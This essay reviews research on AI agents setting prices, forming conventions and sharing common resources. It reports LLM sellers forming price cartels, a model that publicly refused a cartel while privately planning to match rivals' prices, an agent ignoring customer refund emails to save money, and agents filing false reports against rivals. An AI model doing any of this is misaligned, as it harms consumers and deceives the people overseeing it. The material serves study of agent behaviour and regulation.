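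Calvano and his co-authors replied in 2023 that some of the high prices are indeed spurious, since they appear even in markets where collusion cannot be an equilibrium, but that others reflect genuine collusion. The forced price cut helps to separate the two, because a program that is stuck at a high price would not be expected to retaliate. A stricter test is whether each seller's strategy is the best possible response to the other's. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that, in the same simulated market, algorithms more advanced than Q-learning learned much faster and passed this test in some runs. It also points out that sellers cannot learn to collude while their rivals are pricing at random, because a rival pricing at random does not punish price cuts. Finding that heavy exploration prevents collusion is therefore weaker evidence for Abada and Lambin's argument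 than it looks.

The practical objection to Q-learning is that it is slow. The sellers needed about a million periods to settle, which would take 114 years if prices changed once an hour. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* notes that there is also no evidence that firms commonly use it to set prices.

### Sellers built on language models

A language model can set sensible prices without this long training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents into Calvano's market for 300 periods. Each agent saw its own cost, sales and profits, both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, and notes it had written. The prompt did not describe demand or mention that the competitor was a program, and the agents could not exchange messages. Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five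 models that reliably found the best price when it had the market to itself.

Fish and colleagues gave every agent the goal of maximising long-run profit and compared two endings for the instructions. The "profit" wording repeated the goal and included a warning against actions that "undermine profitability". The "undercutting" wording included the point that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. In 21 runs with each, prices ended above the competitive level under both wordings. Under the profit wording, prices were much higher, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The undercutting wording did not teach the agents anything, since all agents given either wording said yes when asked whether a lower price would sell more.

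The latest version, from August 2026, adds a test with the profit wording on GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's leading model. The table shows averages over the last 50 periods, with profit gains calculated with Calvano's formula.

| | Price | Profit per seller | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive level | $1.47 | 22.29 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, profit wording | $1.79 | 27.19 | 43% |
| GPT-4, undercutting wording, told to prefer early profit | $1.69 | 28.25 | 52% |
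| GPT-4, undercutting wording | $1.69 | 28.62 | 55% |
| Monopoly level | $1.92 | 33.75 | 100% |

As Fish and colleagues stress, GPT-5.2 still priced well above the competitive level, but it profited much less from this than GPT-4 did with the same wording. If both sellers had always charged the average price of $1.79, each would have earned about 32.5 per period. Prices must therefore have varied a lot between sellers, runs or periods, so GPT-5.2's agents were worse at settling on a common price than their average suggests.

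The wording affected profits in auctions too. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item, and the highest bidder paid its own bid. Each agent's profit averaged 11.5% of the item's value when the agents were reminded that low bids mean low payments, but only 0.6% when they were reminded that high bids win more often.

### Fear of a price war

Agents with the profit wording wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such writing affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the GPT-4 runs to an early period, replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence warning about price wars, and let it set its price again. The price rose by an average of $0.039, or about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered it by $0.038. Replacing the notes also deleted their other contents, but that alone cannot explain why the two kinds of sentence moved prices in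 opposite directions.

The agents retaliated much less than their worries suggested. When a rival's price was $0.10 lower, an agent with the profit wording charged about $0.01 less in the next period. Suppose both sellers charge $1.80 and each earns 32.7 per period. A seller that cuts its price to $1.70 earns 35.5 at first. If it keeps the lower price and its rival responds at the average rate, the rival will eventually lower its price by about $0.02, and the first seller will still earn 34.5, more than it did before the cut. Agents may react more strongly to a large, sudden cut than this average implies, but Fish and colleagues did not force such a cut, as Calvano and colleagues had.

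The test of patience supports the same conclusion. Sellers that value future profit less should be more willing to undercut, yet telling agents to prefer early profit left the average price unchanged at $1.69, and these agents mentioned price wars more often. The instruction did not specify how strong the preference should be, so the agents may still have been patient enough to sustain a cartel. But together the two results look more like a habit of avoiding price wars than a calculation that undercutting is unprofitable. It is unknown where in the model's training such a habit would come from.

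### Sellers that can talk

Fish's agents could communicate only through prices. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes an auction in which three buyers and three sellers, all language-model agents, could also chat. Their prompts included an instruction to maximize profit and an explanation of how to send messages, but no suggestions about what to say. The price of each trade was halfway between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price, so sellers gained if they all asked for more.

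With every model tested, sellers used the chat to propose minimum prices. One Grok 4 agent wrote, "Fellow sellers, let's coordinate to keep asks high." Some sellers also took turns winning the best trades. OpenAI's o3 model then read the records and scored the illegality of each agent's conduct from 0 to 10. The share of games with a score of 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4.

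These scores are based on o3's judgments of the conversations, and o3 was also one of the models tested. They do not show how much the buyers overpaid, because there is no comparison to prices in the same auction without chat. The prompts may also have discouraged caution, because they told each agent that risk checks were another system's job. In games where sellers could not message each other, some made arrangements with buyers instead. One Claude Opus 4 agent asked for 40 while its partner bid 64, which guaranteed them a trade at 52. That could shut out other sellers, but it is different from a cartel that raises everyone's prices.

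Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight sellers, who all paid a wholesale price of 10. When the sellers had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on price floors by the third round. Sellers without a private channel matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Anthropic describes both as collusion, but the price floors are stronger evidence because sellers do not need an agreement to compete. Identical sellers in full competition would also match prices to the penny, at about 10, and Anthropic does not report the prices in the second case.

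Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing up the products, as in the quantity-setting games that *Institutional AI* (2026) uses to test publicly enforced rules.

### Cartels among vending machines

Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, gives agents more freedom. Each agent runs its own vending machine at a shared location, orders stock, deals with customers and can contact its rivals. Futurism reported in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel there to fix prices.

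Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had contributed to the previous model's misconduct, including dishonesty, in Andon Labs' business simulations. Anthropic removed that training. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the earlier deception, but the model "still engages in price cartels", though less than its predecessors. Anderson writes that both the lying and the cartels disappeared, which goes further than Andon Labs' results.

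The training therefore may have encouraged cartels, but removing it did not eliminate them. Even a partial effect is uncertain, because the two models may differ in other ways and Anthropic mentions dishonesty, not price-fixing, in its account. Without the training, Opus 4.8 also fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. Anthropic says it is looking for training that improves business skills without encouraging misconduct.

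The improvement did not continue with the next model, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it was the only model to initiate price collusion in an Arena match against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, according to NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap this large would still arise by chance about one time in ten with so few runs. In one case, Fable 5 publicly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices.

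Customers in the Arena can lose money even without a cartel, though treating them badly does not guarantee a win. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 refunded customers only $8.54 in total over six runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. In one of these runs, Opus 5 reasoned that it could save money and tokens by ignoring refund emails, since it saw no clear penalty.

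### Petrol stations in Germany

Evidence from real markets is scarcer. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. Nobody published a list of the stations that used it, so they inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden shifts in pricing behaviour, such as more frequent price changes or faster reactions to rivals.

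Comparing stations with and without the software would be misleading if the stations with the most to gain adopted it first. The study therefore used how widely the rest of a station's brand had adopted it, which depends more on decisions at headquarters than on conditions in one town.

The software raised profit margins only where a station had competition, as *Learning to Charge More* also notes. This is the study's most informative result, because if the software had simply become better at estimating what drivers would pay, stations without a local rival should have gained too. In places with two stations, margins rose only when both had adopted the software. In an earlier version of the study, the increase took about a year to appear, which would fit programs that gradually learned not to undercut each other.

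The study thus identifies the software's effect on competition, averaged over the stations that adopted it. It cannot show how the programs produced that effect, because the economists had data on prices but not the programs' code. A year of hourly prices is fewer than 9,000 periods, far too few for Calvano's sellers to have learned anything, so the programs must have worked differently or started with some training. They may not have needed to learn to collude, because a supplier that sells software to competing stations can profit by designing it to compete less. *Learning to Charge More* cites a 2022 result by the economist Joseph Harrington that the supplier's most profitable design raises the industry's profits at consumers' expense.

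### Telling collusion from similarity

Matching prices are weak evidence of collusion between language-model sellers, since copies of a model often make the same choice without contact. If their costs rise together, their prices will probably rise together too, whether they are colluding or fully competing. Three tests are more informative, and the table shows the expected result of each.

| Test | Similar sellers that compete | Sellers that punish undercutting | Sellers stuck on a high price |
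|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the price with the competitive level | About equal | Higher | Higher |
| Force one seller to cut its price | Rivals have no reason to retaliate | Rivals cut too, then prices recover | Rivals do not retaliate |
| Check whether a lasting price cut would pay | No | No, because rivals retaliate | Yes |

Calvano's sellers mostly fit the middle column. Fish's sellers are closer to the last column, because their prices were high but they retaliated too mildly, on average, to make undercutting unprofitable. Anthropic's sellers without a private channel could belong in any column, since their price level is unknown.

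Running different models against each other is another useful check. If prices stay high only when both sellers use the same model and prompt, the likely cause is the sellers' similarity. Fish and colleagues paired an agent given the profit wording with one given the undercutting wording. Both still charged more than the competitive price, so high prices did not require identical instructions. The undercutting agent charged less than its partner and earned more.

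The competitive price is easy to calculate in a simulation, but in a real market it depends on costs and demand that outsiders rarely know. Assad and colleagues avoided this problem by using petrol stations without a local rival as a comparison. Regulators can also test software in a way they can't test human managers, by running a seller's program again with a different rival or a forced price cut. *Learning to Charge More* describes a 2024 proposal for a statistical audit that would use the data pricing programs already collect to check whether their behaviour is plausibly competitive. It also warns that tests for punishment alone will miss sellers that are stuck on a high price, even though their customers pay just as much.

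### A law that requires an agreement

US competition law prohibits agreements to fix prices. Tacit collusion, in which sellers watch each other's public prices and independently decide not to undercut them, is generally legal. The law treats the two differently because a court can order managers to stop making deals, but it is hard to order a manager to ignore a competitor's prices.

Ghaemi points out that antitrust cases usually depend on proof of agreement and intent, and that with pricing agents there may be no proof of either. The messages in the simulated auction would be strong evidence if people had written them. Fish's agents exchanged no messages, and their owners would have asked only for profit. Fable 5's behaviour falls between these two cases, because it refused the agreement but planned to match the prices anyway.

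Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law prohibit certain kinds of pricing program instead of requiring an agreement between sellers. Such a rule could ban programs that punish rivals for cutting prices, and regulators could test for this before or after a complaint. The rule would be harder to define for language models. The same model priced quite differently when a few harmless-looking words in its instructions changed. Approving a model would therefore not be enough, and a list of forbidden phrases would probably miss many that have the same effect.

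In 2026, US law on algorithmic pricing still centres on agreements between firms. All the algorithmic pricing cases that had reached US courts when *Learning to Charge More* appeared in 2025 concerned such agreements. A California law in force since January 2026 applies to shared pricing software that uses competitors' data when the software is part of an agreement or when one firm coerces another into adopting a price. In May 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior official in the US Justice Department, warned companies that they need to understand their pricing technology, saying that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Companies therefore have a poor defence if they plead ignorance, but the warning does not make tacit collusion illegal.

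A company also can't find out whether its pricing software will collude just by asking it. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not.

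## Conventions and shared resources without a ruler

Pricing agents can settle on a common price without communicating, at their customers' expense. This kind of unspoken agreement is useful when it harms nobody outside the group, as when all drivers keep left. Researchers have tested whether language-model agents form such conventions with no one in charge, and whether they limit their use of a shared resource when each would gain by taking more than its share.

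### Agreeing on a name

The usual test for conventions is the naming game, which researchers had already played with simple programs and with people. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with groups of 24 agents, all copies of one model:

1. The software picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. The software shuffles the list for each agent, so that its order can't guide them.
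3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent records both letters and the result. It remembers only its last five games.

The prompt doesn't mention a group, so an agent has a reason to match its current partner but not to bring about general agreement.

Two agents choosing at random from ten letters match one time in ten, so most early games fail. In a version with only two letters, an agent switched after 97% of failures and kept its letter after 99% of successes. More agents therefore remember a letter that gets a few lucky matches, which makes further matches on it more likely. Three of the four models settled on one letter by about round 15, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed in about as many rounds.

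The letters are interchangeable, yet groups settled on some much more often than others. When groups could choose from the whole alphabet, they chose A because each agent preferred it from the start. But groups also developed preferences that new agents did not have. Given only Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance. By its third game it chose M 56.3% of the time. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next in 85% of cases. With the letters swapped throughout that history, it chose Q in only 45%. This small bias grows over many games because agents keep meeting partners that already lean towards M.

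Ashery and colleagues conclude that such a bias is hard to deduce from isolated agents. That is true of agents with empty memories, but the percentages above come from giving a single agent particular histories, so a tester could find the bias without running a group. It is hard to know which histories to try, because five remembered games allow 4⁵ = 1,024 histories with two letters and ten billion with ten letters.

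The researchers also tried to overturn conventions. They filled every agent's memory with one letter, then added committed agents that always played the other. The share of committed agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to a majority of 67% with Llama 2. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter even without committed agents. Experiments with people have put the threshold at about 25%.

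The Llama 3 test used a group of 48 agents, so 2% is a single agent. Those agents remembered only three games, which gave them less experience of the old convention to weigh against the new one. For the other models, the switch had to happen within 30 rounds, and a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

Critics objected that the models may be reproducing what they have read about such experiments, and that it is trivial for an agent to repeat a letter that worked. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the interesting results are the collective bias and the tipping points. A model might well learn to converge from reading about naming games, but it would hardly learn to prefer M to Q that way. The objection is stronger against extending the result to conventions unlike any published game, and a test with letters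 cannot show whether the result holds for those.

### How strongly a majority pulls

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) showed each agent everyone's choice, whereas agents in the naming game see one partner at a time. The agents start with one of two meaningless options at random. One at a time, they see the full list and choose again. They have no memory, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to agree.

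For nine of the ten models, one formula described the choices well:

P = ½ × [1 + tanh(βm)]

P is the probability that an agent chooses the first option. The margin m is the number of agents supporting that option minus the number supporting the other, divided by the group size. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. When β is 0, an agent is equally likely to choose either option, and when β is high, it nearly always joins the majority.

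Suppose 30 of 50 agents support the first option, so m = 0.2. With β = 0.5, the next agent chooses that option 55% of the time, less than the 60% that already support it, so the majority tends to shrink. With β = 3, the figure is 77% and the majority grows, and the dividing line between shrinking and growing is β = 1.

A majority can last without becoming unanimous; with β = 1.5, agreement stays around 93%. Even when everyone agrees, each agent has a probability of about e^(−2β) of dissenting, so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. That number falls below one only if β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

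Larger groups thus need a stronger pull, but for most models the pull weakened as the group grew. It becomes too weak above a limit of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o. GPT-4 Turbo's limit was around 1,000, though only one timed run at that size supports this figure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pull was still stronger than needed at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. A group above its limit could in principle still agree by chance, but the expected time to agreement grows exponentially with group size.

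Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, reports that the study was published in *Science Advances* and quotes De Marzo as saying that every model obeys the same law. The exception is GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaned slightly against small majorities. The study also compares the models' limits with the 150 to 300 people that humans are thought to manage in an informal group. This comparison is loose, since maintaining 150 relationships is a different task from reading a list of 150 choices. The limits also depend as much on the test as on the models. Naming-game groups of 200 agreed without seeing such a list, but they had memories and a reward for matching.

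### When the majority is wrong

Following the majority is harmless if any choice will do. Anthropic tested groups on choices with a right answer, using what psychologists call a hidden profile. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates, Ann and Ben. All four know the same three points in Ann's favour, and each also knows a different point in Ben's favour. If all points count equally, each agent alone sees Ann ahead by three to one, but pooling what they know would put Ben ahead by four to three.

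Anthropic ran 400 such cases for each model, with decisions about hiring, investment and property. The four agents talked and then voted. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85% of cases, and groups running the other models did so in 17% to 36%. The other models' groups did worse than the 50% expected by chance, as one would expect if they voted on the misleading facts they shared. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could weigh the evidence. The groups did worse because agents didn't mention their private facts or didn't press them once the others seemed to agree.

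Telling agents to give more weight to a lone dissenter could help them with the hidden profile but make them easier to deceive. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Where one owner controls all the agents, the simplest remedy is to collect the facts and give them to one agent. Agents cannot do this if their principals want to keep some facts private.

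The hidden-profile test and De Marzo's test used different models, so their results don't show whether a model that readily conforms on meaningless choices also ignores its private evidence on real ones.

### Ostrom's principles as software rules

In all these games the agents want the same result. In a commons, such as a fishery or pasture that many people use, each user gains by taking more, and if all do so they ruin it. Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" made the problem famous. Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had avoided this fate, often for generations and without a government or private owner in charge. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts how she compared field studies and drew out features that lasting institutions tend to share and failed ones tend to lack. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles*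 (2026) and *From Firms to Computation* (2025) between them set out the eight principles:

1. Boundaries are clear, so everyone knows who may use the resource and what it includes.
2. Rules fit local needs and conditions.
3. The people who live under the rules take part in setting them.
4. Monitors who answer to the users watch the resource and how people use it.
5. Sanctions are graduated, with heavier penalties for more serious violations.
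6. Users have an accessible way to settle disputes.
7. Higher authorities recognise the users' right to organise themselves.
8. Large systems have several layers of organisation, one nested inside another.

These are correlations across cases, and communities whose members trust each other may find it easier both to adopt such rules and to protect their fishery. In software, researchers can switch a principle on or off and observe the effect.

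Jeremy Pitt, Julia Schaumeier and Alexander Artikis laid the groundwork for this in 2012 by translating the first six principles into the event calculus, a form of logic that tracks which facts hold after each event. For example, a vote can start an agent's right to a certain share, and a reported violation can raise its penalty level. A program can use these rules to work out at any moment what each agent may do and which sanction applies. The work shows how such institutions can run as software, but it doesn't show whether agents would invent them, because the researchers supplied the rules.

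### Five agents and a lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation to test whether language-model agents restrain themselves without such rules. In its best-known version, a fishery, five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to a maximum of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery is finished. Otherwise, the game lasts 12 months.

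| | Each agent tries to take 10 | Each agent tries to take 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Left after month 1 | 50 | 25 |
| Stock in month 2 | 100 | 50 |
| Left after month 2 | 50 | 0 |
| Average catch per agent over the year | 120 | 25 |

If every agent tries to take 15 tons a month, they want 75 tons in the second month but only 50 are left. Even an entirely selfish agent should want to avoid this. The conflict appears when only one agent takes 15. If the other four keep taking 10 each, the stock falls to 90, 70 and then 30 tons, and the lake is empty in month 4. The others can prevent this by cutting their catches to 8.75 tons each. The greedy agent then catches 180 tons over the year, and each of the others catches 105.

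Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in the fishery and in two equivalent settings, a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best. The resource survived in 53.3% of its runs, compared with 46.7% for Claude 3 Opus and 40% for GPT-4 Turbo. Most of the other models never lasted a year. When a selfish newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, survival fell to 33.3%, although in some runs the original four persuaded the newcomer to catch less. Without the monthly discussion, the better models overused the resource by 22% more.

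Much of the failure looks more like poor arithmetic than greed. In separate tests where each model chose alone, none picked a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time, and scores correlated strongly with how long a model's groups survived. Piatti and colleagues also added a sentence saying that if everyone takes more than a certain amount, the resource will shrink next month. They describe this as a form of moral reasoning, asking "What if everybody does that?", and it lengthened survival by four months on average. But the sentence also included the sustainable amount, which the agents had been getting wrong, so the gain is weak evidence that moral reasoning helped.

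### Reruns and gentler games

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery with three runs per model, and the same models passed and failed as in the original study. Among the newly tested models, DeepSeek-V3 caught 119.4 of a possible 120 tons per agent. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month, but caught the full 120 tons per agent with the added sentence.

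Another experiment suggests that arithmetic was not the whole problem. It replaced the fishery with a shared house filling up with rubbish but kept the same mathematics. GPT-4o-mini and several small Llama models, which had all ruined the lake, now lasted the full year. Agents also discussed taking turns, which they had not done as fishers. They may have picked up from their training text habits about household chores that happened to suit the problem.

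Curvo and colleagues also mixed models in one group:

| Group | Average months survived | Lasted the year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | Every run |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 | 1 of 3 runs |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | No runs |
| 4 GPT-4 Turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 | No runs |

The agents first talk after the first catch, which may already be too late. If each GPT-4o-mini agent takes 20 tons in the first month and each of the others takes 10, the stock recovers to 80 tons with one GPT-4o-mini agent, 60 with two and 40 with three. GPT-4o-mini reduced its catch once its partners explained the problem, and the stronger agents sometimes fished less to make up for it. Four GPT-4 Turbo agents still could not make up for one weak partner, although groups made up only of GPT-4 Turbo agents had a perfect record.

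Newer work suggests that the failures of 2024 are partly out of date. In an example from *Theory of Scene* (2026), five agents were prompted to consider first whether their roles overlapped and whether they were competing for the same thing. Each then took 10 tons without anyone proposing it. Acting alike sent too many agents to one server in the queueing tests, but it helps in the fishery, where the best plan is for all agents to do the same thing. *Kant-Q* (2026) shows this with simple learning programs instead of language models. Programs that learned separately caught an average of 113 tons each, with unequal shares, while programs that had to learn one action for the whole group caught 120 tons each.

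*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) used a similar pool with four agents and varied how much power one of them had. In the equal version, all four choose at once and each may take up to $30 from a pool of $120. A "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and may take everything that remains. The table shows how many of five runs lasted all 12 rounds.

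| Model | Equal power | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Equal agents did far better than in 2024, but they also had less to gain by taking more. Every round, each agent earns one point for each $3 it takes, plus a quarter of a point for each dollar left in the pool. An agent that takes $3 more therefore gains 1 point and loses 0.75, for a net gain of 0.25. In GovSim, an agent keeps the full value of every extra ton. This difference probably explains why GPT-4o-mini, which emptied Curvo's lake at once, never failed here when agents had equal power. The evidence that a king does damage is more convincing, because the pool and the payoffs were the same in all three versions.

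### Whether reasoning models cooperate less

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering, which might make it better at spotting the selfish move. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested this with a public goods game, in which agents contribute tokens to a common pot instead of taking from one. Each of seven agents gets 20 tokens per round. The software multiplies a group's contributions by 1.6 and divides the total equally among the group's members. If all seven are in one group, a contributed token brings the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.23 to the agent that gave it.

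Every round, agents also choose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, an agent can spend a token to give another agent one token or take three from it.

| | Tokens contributed, out of 20 | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| People (a 2006 experiment) | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0.05 |
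| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 |

All five reasoning entries gave less than all four ordinary models. But these are OpenAI models from one period, and they differ from the others in more than reasoning. The three settings of o3-mini are a better test because only the amount of reasoning changes, and there the contributions rise with more of it. (The figures for o3-mini's high setting and for o1-preview come from single runs.)

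Other results also suggest that reasoning is not the cause. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), groups running the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 often sustained a shared resource for nearly the maximum of 50 rounds, while groups running GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 typically lasted about 30. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents lost nothing by helping others and gained nothing by withholding help. OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17% of the best possible result, compared with 50% for the weaker o3-mini, but capability and cooperation were almost unrelated across eight models.

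*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that the company that trained a model explained more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation did. Four leading Anthropic models cooperated about 70% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated between 1.5% and 6.3% of the time.

### Sanctions and home-made laws

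Sanctions have a mixed record when agents apply them to each other. Nearly all the cooperative models in Guzman Piedrahita's game joined the group with sanctions, but they hardly punished anyone and mostly sent rewards, which only move tokens from one agent to another. Enforcement may therefore explain little of their high contributions. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), adding a punishment stage slightly lowered contributions, and agents that contributed more received more punishment. Calling the penalty a "fee" or "deduction" made no difference.

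Agents can also turn sanctions against rivals. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report each other for breaking rules and immediately removed any agent that was reported. In two simulated markets, badly behaved agents filed false reports, and honest agents disappeared almost as fast as dishonest ones. In a fishery, agents that had picked up bad habits from unrelated training mostly reported real violations, presumably because overfishing hurt them too. Tracking the reliability of each agent's past reports reduced the abuse.

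*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested Ostrom's third principle by letting the agents of a GovSim fishery write their own laws. An agent proposes a law as a short program, software tries it on a copy of the fishery, and the agents vote. Laws that pass run automatically every round. They can limit catches, move money through a common treasury or expel a member. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round and drops out if its catch and savings fall short.

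When fish were plentiful, groups without laws got through 12 rounds with nobody starving in 21 of 40 runs, and groups with laws in 30 of 40. The difference is suggestive but not statistically significant after correction for Rehm's six comparisons (p = 0.21). When the lake shrank until it could yield only 28 units per round, enough for four agents, laws raised the count from 0 to just 1 of 40.

The agents often proposed laws to expel a member, but when the test run named that member, the laws passed only 1.6% of the time, compared with 35% for catch limits. Rehm then put one expulsion law to a vote in different forms. It passed 8% of the time when the test run named who would go, and 55% when the removal would happen only in some later crisis. Extended reasoning raised survival to 11 of 40 runs, but always by shrinking the membership. Starting with 100 units in the treasury raised survival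 to the same level, and in ten of those eleven runs all five members remained at the end. Taking part in making the rules therefore helped little when every workable rule left some member worse off.

### What the games leave out

The fish in these games are numbers in a prompt, so an agent loses nothing outside the run when they are gone. The agents also have exact figures for the remaining stock and its regrowth rate, which people who share a real fishery or a computer network rarely have. Most models were trained on text about the tragedy of the commons, so some may recognise the exercise and give the answer the literature recommends.

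Most of the groups consisted of copies of one model. An open system would mix models that cooperate 70% of the time with others that almost never do. In Curvo's mixed groups, one or two weak members could be enough to ruin a lake.

The resource users Ostrom studied also stayed in one place, among neighbours who remembered what they had done. Anthropic points out that an owner can copy an agent or give it a new purpose at will. An owner that adds a copy can claim a second share of the resource, much as a bidder can profit from using false names in an auction. Expulsion also has little effect if the owner can start a fresh copy with a clean record. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that agents maintain, accepts that sanctions cannot deter an agent that keeps no memory, so it uses them to contain the agent, for example by slowing it down. It also makes operators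 responsible for checking their agents' standing.

Copying also makes committed minorities easy to create. Finding 250 people in a group of a thousand who will push the same alternative at every meeting is hard, but the owner of an agent can start 250 copies with one instruction. With some models and conventions, far fewer would be enough.

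## Rules enforced by a public governance graph

The agents that shared a lake had to restrain themselves or vote on laws as they went along. A designer can instead write the rules before any agent starts. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, called such rules social laws. One of their examples was a planned building at Stanford University with about a hundred mobile robots, which different members of a department would program. If the robots had to negotiate at every encounter, they might do little else. A law that every robot keeps to the right prevents head-on collisions without negotiation.

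A social law limits what each programmer may do, but it also lets the programmer predict what other robots will do. Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out this trade-off for robots on an n-by-n grid. Under their strictest law, all the robots circulate along one winding loop through every square. They cannot collide, even without sensors, but a robot going to the square just behind it has to travel almost the whole loop, which is 9,999 steps on a 100-by-100 grid. A looser law lays one-way lanes over the grid and gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrives first. A trip that takes t steps on an empty grid then takes about t + 2n, so a 100-step trip on the 100-by-100 grid takes roughly 300. This law requires robots that can sense their immediate neighbours, and its guarantee covers only on the order of the square root of n robots.

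Both laws also depend on everyone obeying them. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that when agents have different designers, it may be irrational for them to obey some laws. Agents have their own reason to keep right when others do, as with any convention, but a ban on collusion has to be enforced.

### Blocking an act or punishing it

Electronic institutions are software for settings where agents come from different developers and may cheat. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) describes one that can run any set of rules written in a standard format. The software divides activity into scenes, such as a round of an auction. Each scene is a graph in which the points are stages of the conversation and the arrows are the messages that lead from one stage to the next. An outside agent can talk only to its own "governor", a program that passes its messages on for checking. In one example,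 a buyer called BIGWire bid 18 euros for zero units. The software rejected the bid, and the governor told BIGWire that the bid had failed.

Making a forbidden act impossible in this way is called regimentation. Enforcement instead leaves the act possible but penalizes it. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that some norms can only be enforced. A library, for example, cannot make it impossible to return a book late. Esteva's software has to deal with both kinds of norm. It can block an invalid bid, but once a buyer accepts an offer, the governor can only track the obligation to pay until the buyer pays.

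Another option is to let an act happen and undo it if it breaks a rule. Suppose a rule forbids throwing a six. The only way to block sixes in advance is to ban throwing the die, but a system that can undo a throw needs to cancel only the sixes. Databases similarly reverse an update that conflicts with another one.

Blocking makes a system more predictable but less flexible. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that designers may be tempted to turn every norm into a hard constraint once an activity is digital. A driverless taxi that cannot exceed the speed limit also cannot hurry a passenger to hospital. They propose four responses to deliberate violations:

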